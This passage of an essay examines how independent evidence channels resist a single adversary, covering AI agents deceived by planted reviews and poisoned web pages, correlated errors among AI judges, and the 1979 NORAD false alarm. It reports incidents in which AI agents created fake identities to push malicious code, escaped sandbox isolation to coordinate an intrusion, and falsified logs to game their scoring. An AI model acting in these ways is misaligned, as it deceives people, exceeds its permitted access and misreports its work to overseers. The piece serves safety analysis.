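An owner can get a channel protected against false routes by signing the domain's DNS records, which an attacker cannot forge without the owner's key. One of those records can name the issuers allowed to certify the site. From 15 March 2027, all issuers must also obey instructions in that record about which customer account may apply for a certificate and which method of checking to use. If the owner permits only checks that read a code from the signed records, an attacker who captures every route still cannot supply the code. In 2022, only 5.6% of the domains that Cimaszewski and colleagues studied had fully signed records, so few owners were ready to use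 this defence.

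## Experiments on AI agents given false evidence

A certificate issuer counts the locations that found the code and applies a fixed rule to the total. An AI agent, a program in which a language model searches, reads and acts for a user, usually has no such rule. It gathers web pages or the outputs of other programs, and the model decides which claims to accept. If one attacker wrote several of the pages, the agent has the same problem as the German officers who compared Garbo's reports with Tate's.

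People who investigate events using public web pages already face this problem. Dekens's *Evidence Poisoning* describes how a fake screenshot can spread from one account to others, then into an article and an AI-written summary, until an analyst finds what looks like a cluster of evidence. An agent that reads all of these may count one source several times, and the next reader may treat the agent's answer as yet another source.

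*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether language models recognise copied reports, using claims about invented people so that the models had only the reports to go on. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of false claims after a single report, so repetition could add little. Gemini Pro accepted no false claims when given a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. But it mostly called the claims false, and it evidently did the same to true ones, since models accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates. When it could also answer "unsure", it correctly did so for every claim with the note, but an attacker will not supply such a note.

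Adding more agents helps little if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed accepted rumours more than half the time. This held under majority voting and when another model reviewed their conclusions, even though the reviewer could read the original material. Models also share some errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim estimate in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that ten AI judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

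### Four intrusion detectors

Companies run intrusion detectors, programs that watch network traffic for attacks, and some now use language models to sort the many alarms. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested what happens when some of the detectors are wrong. Four detectors examined network connection records from a 2017 laboratory data set. Three labelled each connection as harmless or as one of five kinds of attack, and the fourth could report only "normal" or "unusual". A language model read the four answers and each detector's reported confidence, then gave a verdict or passed the case to a human.

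Zhang then replaced the answers of up to three detectors with the same wrong answer, which was "harmless" for an attack and a randomly chosen attack for a harmless connection. The false answers carried the same confidence as the detectors' correct ones, so the model could not use confidence to spot them. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the same detectors were corrupted throughout a batch. Passing a case to a human counts as an error.

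| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 71 | 31 | 0 |
| Vote weighted by reliability, estimated from agreement | 100 | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Language model alone (Qwen, 7 billion parameters) | 100 | 72 | 29 | 7 |
| Language model alone (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 97 | 50 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen with a check on raw data | 100 | 100 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama with a check on raw data | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84 |
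| Fixed rule with the same check | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| The check alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The language models did about as badly as a simple vote. With one or two corrupted detectors, most of their errors were refusals to decide. With three, they gave the false answer in roughly half the cases, and asking them to reason step by step never raised accuracy above 13%. When they followed the corrupted detectors, 95% of their explanations cited the number of detectors that agreed, a number the adversary controlled.

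The weighted vote also failed, because it scores each detector by how well it agrees with the rest. Two detectors that always give the same false answer agree perfectly with each other, so the method rated the corrupted pair as almost certainly reliable.

The check compares a connection's raw measurements with known examples of harmless traffic and of each attack, and finds the closest match. The corruption changed only the detectors' answers, so the measurements were a protected channel. When three detectors were corrupted, the models reached 84% to 88% accuracy with the check, but at most 8% when they read only the detectors' answers.

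The check alone, however, was right every time, so adding the detectors and a language model could only reduce accuracy. The gain from 8% to 84% therefore measures the value of evidence the adversary could not control, and is a poor measure of the models' skill in using it. Models with the check still gave the false answer 100 times, even though the check pointed to the right one. In 91% of these cases, the model's explanation cited the check, usually as support for the wrong answer.

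Like a protected meter on a power grid, the check helped most when the system gave it authority over the channels it was testing. When Zhang instead added the check as a fifth voter in a weighted vote, accuracy with three corrupted detectors was only 53%, because the other voters often outvoted it.

That authority becomes a problem when the check is wrong. Zhang mislabelled 5% to 30% of the known examples, which cut the accuracy of the check alone to between 90% and 59%. The faulty check then overrode four correct detectors, and the system's accuracy fell almost as far. The five-way vote stayed at 98% accuracy or better with at most one corrupted detector. With three corrupted, its accuracy was 27% at the lowest level of mislabelling, compared with 81% for the better model with the check, and 7% at the highest level, compared with 52%.

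An operator choosing between the two methods needs to estimate how likely it is that one adversary controls several detectors. At the lowest level of mislabelling, giving the check authority loses about eight percentage points when at most one detector is corrupted and gains 54 when three are. If those were the only possibilities, giving the check authority would be the better choice once the chance of three corrupted detectors exceeded about 13%. An operator whose four detectors all take updates from one server might reasonably raise that estimate when an intruder gets into the server.

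All the models in this experiment had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh evidence better. The corruption followed a fixed procedure and did not adapt to the check. The check is independent of an attacker who tampers with the detectors, but it reads the same raw measurements they do, so it is not independent of an attacker who changes those measurements by disguising the traffic itself.

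### Telling an agent to seek a second source

An agent that reads restaurant reviews has no raw data on the kitchen, so researchers have tried telling agents to look for independent support before they act on a claim. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) planted reviews in which supposed customers described dangers at tour companies, taxi services and other travel businesses. Each review recommended an alternative business that the researchers had invented. An attack succeeded if the agent named the invented business as its main or only recommendation.

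Planted reviews warning that the real businesses were dangerous worked for 60% of requests, against 0.7% when there were no planted reviews. Reviews that accused the businesses of dishonesty instead worked only 8% of the time, so the agents were reacting specifically to the safety warning. Two commercial filters that look for hidden commands let most of the reviews through because the reviews contained none. In a test on a page of 120 reviews, four planted ones worked 74% of the time and 32 worked 78% of the time. The agents needed so little corroboration that an attacker had little reason to add more.

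Zendel and colleagues then instructed the agents to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it resembled each other in wording, timing or structure. The agents could mention such a claim but could not reject a business because of it without independent support. Across three models and 450 answers, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the most easily deceived model, it fell from 88% to 8.7%. The agents still mentioned the warnings in 98% of cases, but the share of cases in which they rejected a real business because of a warning fell from 91% to 4%.

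A genuine warning from one customer, such as the first diver to be given faulty equipment, would also have to wait for corroboration. Nobody has measured how many such warnings the instruction would set aside. The agent may pass an unverified warning on to the traveller, which would reduce the harm, but the researchers mainly counted mentions in the agents' reasoning, which a traveller may never see.

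Discounting sources that resemble each other also has drawbacks. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) found that ignoring a group's agreement reduces accuracy when the group is right, as when honest customers all report that a diving school is dangerous. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites a smaller effect, in which notes about sources also reduced the weight models gave to documents that were not copies. The reduction was 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, equivalent to lowering the documents' likelihood ratio by 4% to 11%.

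The attacker in these tests wrote the same reviews whether or not the agent had the instruction. Suppose that a real danger leads to a second, differently worded complaint in 50% of cases, and that an attacker who does not know the rule produces one in 5% of cases. The second complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 10. An attacker who knows the rule might produce one in 95% of cases, which would lower the ratio to about 0.5 and make the second complaint slight evidence that the danger is invented. The agent sees the same two reviews in both situations and cannot tell from them which ratio applies, because the attacker chose the wording, the dates and the names of the supposed customers.

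### Planted pages that support each other

Other researchers have studied attackers who do supply corroboration. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked research agents, which split a question into smaller ones, search the web for each and write a long report. For each of 25 questions, they prepared five false documents that together argued for a misleading conclusion. Each document took the argument a step further and relied on the others, so the set looked like several sources arriving at the same view. The false documents had to compete with real search results for the agent's attention.

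On average, 26.4% of a report's content matched the false documents. This is a weighted share of claims, in which a causal explanation counts for more than a single fact, so it is not the attack's success rate. On a subset of ten questions, the share was 38.5%. It fell to 27.9% when the documents no longer built on one another, so the appearance of mutual support accounted for about ten percentage points.

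Most of the damage came from the agent's follow-up questions. A false document found early in the search led the agent to ask questions that suited the attacker, and searches on those questions brought up more false documents. Pan and colleagues tested this by swapping the lists of questions between runs.

| Questions taken from a run with | One false document available | Five available |
|---|---|---|
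| One false document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five false documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Four extra documents made no difference when the agent was asking the questions from the weaker attack. An agent that searches for corroboration itself can therefore fail as the auditors did when they wrote to Peregrine's bank at an address taken from Peregrine's own statement, because the attacker has suggested what to search for. Reminding the agent of the original question at every step reduced the false share from 38.5% to 18.3%. An attacker who knew about the reminder could write documents that matched the original question more closely.

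The simulation left out search engines' spam filters and their preference for established sites, so Pan and colleagues regard their web figures as an upper bound. Getting five false documents into real search results would be harder for some topics than for others.

A single page can also appear to corroborate its own claim. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same false claim in three increasingly elaborate forms: a bare assertion in a personal post, a guide or ranking, and a page resembling an official one, with ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback apparently supporting the claim. This design separates the effect of the claim from the effect of its apparent support. The certificates add as little corroboration as the extra colleagues on Arup's video call, because whoever wrote the page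 also supplied them.

In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an attack program that, unlike the attackers in these two studies, learned from failure. It inserted forged documents into an agent's search results, examined how the agent had reasoned, and revised its methods over three rounds. One method it developed was to have several forged documents support the same false claim. The defending agent also received updates describing the attacker's known methods.

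The researchers tested five language models on questions that required facts from several documents. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used forged evidence, or if it noticed a conflict it could not resolve and refused to answer. Across rounds, the average success rate was between 64% and 75% before each update to the defences and between 60% and 65% afterwards. The success rate of the better of two fixed attacks fell much further after an update, from 56% to 37.5%.

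These totals overstate how well the learning attacker deceived agents. Averaged over all models and question sets, agents with updated defences used forged evidence in about 17% of cases in the final round and refused to answer in about 48%. The better fixed attack got agents to use forged evidence in about 24% of cases, so the learning attacker's advantage came from preventing answers. Preventing answers is enough for an attacker who wants to delay a decision, but a refusal does much less harm than a false belief if the agent can ask a person to settle the conflict.

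The program also had access to the agent's full reasoning after every attempt. British officers had a similar advantage when they read the Abwehr's radio traffic. Someone who plants pages on the public web usually sees at most what the agent does, so they would probably learn more slowly.

### The page and its screenshot

Some agents operate a web browser, where a false belief about a page can lead them to click the wrong button or pay the wrong person. In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) add a gate that allows such an agent's action only if separate programs confirm the facts it depends on, such as who will receive an e-mail. One program reads the page's code, another reads the text in a screenshot, and a third reads the description the browser prepares for blind users.

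The paper multiplies the programs' error rates to get an upper bound on the chance that all of them wrongly confirm the same false fact. This requires all the errors to be independent together, but the paper assumes only that each pair is independent, which is enough for two programs but not for three. Suppose two coins are tossed, and someone writes down "heads" if they match and "tails" otherwise. Any two of the three results are independent, yet all three are heads one time in four, while multiplying their probabilities gives one in eight.

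A more serious problem is that the browser makes the screenshot from code the page's owner writes, so an attacker who controls the page can give all three programs the same false information. Zhang and colleagues state that the multiplied bound does not apply if one adversary controls all these channels and the record of where the page came from.

The experiments also included attacks on two channels at once, but the results could not show how far the formula's bound might be wrong. Two programs without the latest protections each accepted every false page on its own, and together they also accepted every one, as the formula predicts from 1 × 1. With the protections in place, the joint attacks never succeeded, which also fits the formula. A useful test would need programs that fail some of the time. If two programs each failed on the same 10% of pages, they would fail together on 10%, ten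 times the 1% that the formula predicts.

Using several channels still helped against attacks that deceived only one of them. Of the 70 attacks based on a false belief, 40% got through when the gate consulted a single program, and none did when it consulted all three. In separate tests, a language model judged actions poorly. GPT-5.4 approved 99% of the unsafe actions in a set of 500 tasks. On another set of 200 tasks, a version that had to give structured reasons approved 85% of them, and a majority vote over five answers from the same model approved 88%.

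### Evidence the attacker cannot write

The gate could also use facts from outside the page, including the user's instruction, the browser's record of the site's address and a separately stored list of approved sites. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who saw each refusal and could try again up to five times with a new approach. None of the 200 tasks ended in an unsafe action, while an agent without the gate carried out 47% of the unsafe actions. Rewording a page could not add its site to the approved list. This is the most direct evidence among these experiments that a protected channel can withstand an attacker who adapts, although it was a simulation with a limited number of attempts.

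An instruction to seek corroboration is still worth adding to an agent that reads reviews. It takes almost no effort to add, and many attackers will post the same complaint everywhere without finding out how the agent works. However, the evidence for the instruction does not cover attackers who have read it. Zendel and colleagues published theirs in full for others to use, so attackers can read it too.

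To resist that attacker, the agent needs a source that reviewers cannot write to. A booking site could share its records of which accounts paid for a dive and how long each has existed. An attacker could still buy a few dives to get genuine-looking accounts, but each false review would then cost as much as a dive. A public register can show whether a diving school has a licence, provided the agent takes the register's address from its owner's settings and not from a review. The register won't show whether the air tanks were faulty last week, so a lone warning about them may justify a phone call to the school's inspector before the agent books.

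Agents that rely on such sources will sometimes hold back legitimate actions. In a browser test, the gate allowed 30 of 35 harmless actions and referred the other five to the user because it could not verify the sites they led to.

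## AI systems that act on several channels themselves

An AI agent can be deceived by planted reviews, but it can also produce false evidence itself. To keep a person deceived, it would have to gain access to the channels that person relies on, put matching content on them, find out whether the person believes it, and keep this up for as long as the person might check. AI agents did parts of this in two incidents in July 2026, although nobody had told them to deceive anyone.

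### Invented supporters for a software change

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what attackers could do with the most capable AI models. That July it gave seven models hacking exercises on two simulated networks, in 122 runs overall. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

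In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer must approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

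The fake identities created false corroboration. If three developers have each tried a change and recommend it, a maintainer has something close to three separate tests. Here one agent wrote under every name and could add another with almost no effort. Suppose a good change attracts three supporters one time in ten, while an agent that can open accounts at will supplies them nine times in ten. Three supporters are then evidence against the change, with a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1.

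The maintainer had better evidence in the code. The agent had written the code too, but nothing the accounts wrote could change what the code would do when it ran. Reading it was like opening one of Trafigura's containers. Reading the code protects a project only if the reader can recognise malicious code, and a more capable agent might hide it better. AISI credits human review and ordinary security practice, but warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

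AISI discovered the activity when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but this is a poor estimate of how often agents behave this way. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The runs were also not independent, because an agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, where later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, though others broke the rules when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Even so, Scientific American reports that AISI called this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against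 a real person without specific instructions to do so.

### Isolated agents that found each other

Earlier that month, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack.

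OpenAI says that its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many sandboxes relied on the same internal service for installing software, and agents used it as a message board. Someone counting sandboxes would have found over a thousand separate agents but missed the service that connected them.

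OpenAI had already received warnings. On 27 June its staff traced an alert to agents that were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July OpenAI took the service offline, removed a shared login and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. Closing a known link between channels therefore does not show that the channels are independent.

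The agents also had much in common before they communicated. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Once in contact, they adopted each other's aims. METR counted 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was outside their task, but expected it to help the group. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with that agent.

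These figures cover only agents that had found the board, which most of the tens of thousands in the test never did. They still show why copies of a model are not independent witnesses. If a company has several copies watch for misconduct and none reports any, that is limited evidence that none occurred, because the copies may have adopted a common aim. Common control limited the value of the water director's three reports in the same way.

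### Making every measurement agree

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to pass their tests without a real solution. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) had described the general problem. Developers often judge a capable AI system by several measurements of the outcome they want. If the system can influence those measurements, it may learn to make them all indicate success instead of achieving the outcome. Comparing the measurements won't reveal this because they all agree, just as a power grid's consistency check misses false readings chosen to agree with each other.

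Roger and colleagues looked for signs of tampering inside the model. They built four sets of text examples, each with several measurements of whether something had happened, and trained language models to predict the measurements. The task was to separate real successes from cases in which every measurement was positive only because of tampering. A model that predicts the measurements correctly in both cases may compute them differently, and a detector might pick up that difference. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the sets but fell well short of perfect detection. They built the tampering into the examples, so the results could not show whether a model would tamper unprompted.

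The 2026 agents believed that the scoring program would check whether their answers were right and whether the log of their actions showed that they had obtained them properly, and they tried to defeat both checks. They soon worked out how to get the answers by a forbidden route, which would satisfy the first check. Hundreds of agents then worked on the second by trying to make the tasks easier, falsify the logs or interfere with the scoring. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

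The agents made only partial progress. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the logs it examined, and all of them were small, obvious tests. It found no case of an agent erasing earlier evidence against itself. The agents were also wrong about the scoring and spent days trying to defeat a log check that OpenAI had never switched on.

### An investigation that relied on one of the suspects

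METR had to reconstruct all this from records that some of the agents had tried to falsify. It had about 1,300 logs, most of them very long, and its team spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators could not read everything, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarize the logs.

The summaries had ordinary faults: one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and had given it an innocent description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second analysis agent, running on the same model, to review the case, and it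 also leaned toward the first agent's point of view. It replied that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

METR saw no sign that its analysis agents had lied, but said it could not rule this out and was not confident it would have noticed. The investigators checked samples by hand. They also drew 100 messages at random from the board, searched the logs for the action that produced each one, and concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Comparing the two records was useful, but OpenAI supplied both, and agents had gained administrator access to the board's server before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that those agents had altered the copy in any important way.

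Hugging Face provided a check that did not pass through OpenAI. It reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the logs show the agents losing access at that time. This supports the timeline but cannot confirm what the agents were trying to achieve.

### Models that make the same mistakes

METR could have reduced its dependence on GPT-5.6 Sol by also using another company's model, if OpenAI had been willing to share the logs that way. A second model adds more if it makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same answer on the questions both got wrong.

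On the first leaderboard the models agreed in 42% of these cases, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second they agreed in 60%, compared with an expected 33%. When 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs fitted vacancies, their errors were also correlated. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, working at the same time, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues used a measure that also takes into account the probabilities a model assigns to each answer.

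Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly, so a single answer has odds of 4 to 1 of being right. If the models err independently and choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on has odds of 48 to 1. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the odds fall to about 27 to 1. If they are also both wrong on 10% of the questions instead of 4%, the odds fall to about 12 to 1. The second model still helps, but the resulting odds are a quarter of what they would be if the errors were independent.

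Larger panels have the same problem. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 exam questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

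Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong together 51 times, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. A reader who assumed the models were independent would have put the odds that a unanimous answer was right at about 10,000 to 1, when they were 10 to 1.

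Hossain and colleagues also tested some of the strongest models of 2026. For each panel, the table gives the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's.

| Panel | Judges | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 1.9 |
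| Those six and five small open models | 11 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from competing companies and were each right about 92% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models doubled the panel's independence because the weaker models made different mistakes, but it did not always improve the verdicts. On one data set, a vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11.

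Hard questions could explain some of this, since they can mislead even judges that have nothing in common. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) makes this point about its own finding that 32 models sometimes all contradicted the human answer. Kohli tried to correct for difficulty by grouping questions by how much the 100 people disagreed. Even with ten groups, difficulty accounted for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. If difficulty is the cause, a new model may not help, because it may fail on the same questions. The cause matters less to someone who only has the verdicts, since judges that fail together on hard questions still provide less evidence than their number suggests. Changing the type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different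 kind of AI judge made many of the same errors, but its data could not establish why.

### A limit on adding critics

Gutiérrez (2025), in *The Flaws of Others*, gives a theorem for AI critics that check another system's claims. Let $\alpha$ be the share of claims that are false, and let $c$ be the share of those false claims that lie in a blind spot common to all the critics. Outside the blind spot, each critic independently catches a false claim with probability $s$. If people remove every false claim that a critic flags, the share of claims that are false and survive $m$ critics is

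$$\alpha\,[\,c + (1-c)(1-s)^m\,].$$

As $m$ grows, the second term vanishes, leaving $\alpha c$. Suppose 10% of claims are false, a fifth of those are in the blind spot, and each critic catches half of the rest. One critic reduces the false claims to 6%, three reduce them to 3%, and ten reduce them to just over 2%, which is the limit however many similar critics are added. The expression has the same form as the one for several channels under common control, with $c$ in place of $q$.

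More critics also raise more false alarms. If each critic independently flags 5% of true claims by mistake, ten critics will flag about 40% of them. Going from three critics to ten removes one more percentage point of false claims but adds much unnecessary review. Gutiérrez concludes that only a different kind of check can lower the floor, such as new evidence, human expertise or a formal proof.

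The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a blind spot, so the hard part is measuring $c$. A company could plant known errors and count how many no critic catches. That would give a fair estimate for accidental errors, but a system trying to deceive the critics could put its false claims where it predicted the critics would fail. If nine-tenths of its false claims were in the blind spot, even an unlimited number of critics would only reduce the 10% to 9%. A copy of the critics' own model would have an advantage in predicting what they miss.

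### How near common control is

One reading of the 2026 incidents is that they fell far short of control over everything a person sees. The agents worked for days, whereas the British ran German spies for years. The agents also had their safeguards switched off and, in many cases, had tasks they could not complete honestly. In the logs METR read, agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, never a human. They were also easy to notice. They crashed the software service, some broke their own runs while experimenting, and AISI's monitoring caught the Mythos 5 agent within days. Neither investigation found an AI system that had kept a particular person misinformed through several channels for weeks.

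On the other reading, the agents needed stolen passwords, invented people and access to other companies' computers because they had started with so little access. The water company's AI assistant handles the director's mail, summary and display by design, so it could make the three reports agree without hacking anything. It would not need a grand motive either. The agents in both incidents deceived in order to finish a task, and an assistant told to get the pump repaired by Friday might have a similar reason to hide a delay.

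The two readings differ most over how long a deception could last. Suppose the director has a 2% chance each day of coming across something that contradicts the false story, such as a remark from an engineer in the corridor. Her chance of discovering the deception within 90 days is then about 84%, which supports the view that sustained control is hard. But if nearly everything she learns about the pump comes through the assistant, the daily chance might be 0.1%, and the 90-day chance only about 9%.

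A better model might keep a story consistent for longer, but in this example the company's decisions about access matter more. The incidents therefore give little reason to think such control exists today. They are also weak evidence about an assistant with wide access, because none of the agents had that kind of access to a person's information. They do show that agents will sometimes invent supporters and falsify records when a task seems to require it. OpenAI missed much of this while it was happening. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

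## How to find out whether channels are independent

On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the warning did not look like a local fault, because it appeared in Colorado, at the Pentagon, at the Pentagon's backup centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. But all four displays depended on one computer system at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado. A simulated attack had entered NORAD's live warning display by mistake, and the system automatically sent it to the other three centres.

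Some sensors also reported directly to the command centres. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported that officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed contradictions within 60 seconds (forwarded in Odom 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's display showed over 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in under six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

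*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's account of three calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Gates says an aide woke Brzezinski to report about 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. If the second call relied on the same computers as the first, it added no evidence. Gates places the calls in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to another false alarm the following June.

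### Tracing a channel back to the event

To find out whether reports are independent, an investigator can trace each one back from the reader to the event. She lists every point where somebody or something could change the content, including sensors, databases, translators and couriers, and anything that determines which source people consult, such as a telephone directory. Next to each point, she notes who can make changes there and who could give themselves permission to do so. She should take this information from the systems' own settings, because an AI assistant trying to hide its access could leave some of it out of any list it provided.

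In symbols, let $C_i$ be the set of points at which someone could falsify channel $i$. A cut set $S$ contains at least one point from every channel:

$$S \cap C_i \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The investigator wants the smallest such set. She can first check whether any single point lies on every channel, then try pairs. A dozen points make only 66 pairs, so she can do this on paper.

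American missile warning shows why the trace must cover each kind of event separately. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report by Hart and Goldwater (1980), explains that satellites and a radar called Pave Paws sent data directly to all four command centres. Data from every other sensor went only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. If submarines launched missiles, SAC could check NORAD's display against two direct feeds, one detecting the heat of the rocket motors and the other using radar echoes. The radars that would have confirmed an attack by land-based missiles reported through NORAD. Anyone who controlled both NORAD's computers and the satellite feed could therefore have shown SAC a land-based attack with radar confirmation, so the smallest cut set had two points.

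A trace also has to follow the real equipment, because lines that are separate on a plan may meet somewhere. In November 1961 SAC lost contact with NORAD and three early-warning radar stations at the same time. The lines were supposed to be independent, so this looked like the start of an attack. A press account, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, describes officers trying to check with Colorado Springs and finding those lines dead too. One telephone switch in Colorado had caused all the failures, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence*. The crew of an American bomber resolved the question of whether there was an attack by contacting one of the radar stations directly.

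Even a careful investigator can miss a point. NORAD's commander reported that four months of investigation had not reproduced the exact failure of November 1979 (Hartinger 1980). If engineers could not work out afterwards how test data had reached the live display, they would probably not have listed that path beforehand.

### Four reports and one assistant

Suppose a finance chief must decide whether to pay £3 million for 40 machines that a supplier says it has delivered to a depot. Four reports agree that the machines are there. An AI assistant has broad access to the company's systems.

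| Channel | Points where someone could change the content | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Depot scanner, stock database | Edit the database |
| AI-written summary | Depot scanner, stock database, assistant | Write the summary |
| E-mail from the depot manager | Manager, mail system | Send or alter company mail |
| Call to the manager's number in the directory | Directory, telephone system, manager | Replace the number |

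The assistant can falsify every channel, so one point is enough. It can defeat even the call-back, because it can edit the directory.

The trace also identifies a suspect she may not have considered, the depot manager. He could scan in machines that never arrived, which would falsify the dashboard and the summary, and then lie by e-mail and telephone. He is also a cut set of one, and restricting the assistant's access would not stop him.

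The finance chief now sends an employee to the depot. The employee finds her own way there, chooses which crates to open, and reports in person. An adversary would have to control her and either the assistant or the manager, so the smallest cut set has two points. An ordinary convenience can easily undo this gain.

| Arrangement | Smallest cut set |
|---|---|
| No visit | 1 |
| Employee chooses the route and reports in person | 2 |
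| Assistant books the visit and supplies the address | 1 |
| Employee chooses the route, but the assistant relays her report | 1 |

In the third row, the assistant can send her to another depot that holds similar machines. In the fourth, it can rewrite what she found. Software that compares the five reports and shows the finance chief a green tick would also be a single point of control if she looked only at the tick.

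The size of a cut set matters because an adversary has to control all of it. Suppose the assistant, the manager and the employee each have an independent 1% chance of deceiving the finance chief. Without the visit, the chance that the assistant or the manager deceives her is 1.99%, which limits the likelihood ratio to about 50. With the visit, the employee must deceive her too, and the limit rises to about 5,000. If an honest employee would still mistake the wrong machines for the right ones one time in 20, the limit is about 845. These figures depend on the three being independent. If the manager is married to the employee, the visit may add very little.

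### Tests that can reveal dependence

An investigator who cannot see inside a channel can plant a small discrepancy and see where it reappears. The finance chief might have a clerk change the stock database from 40 machines to 41 for an afternoon. If the depot manager's e-mail that day also gives 41, whoever wrote it was reading the database instead of counting crates.

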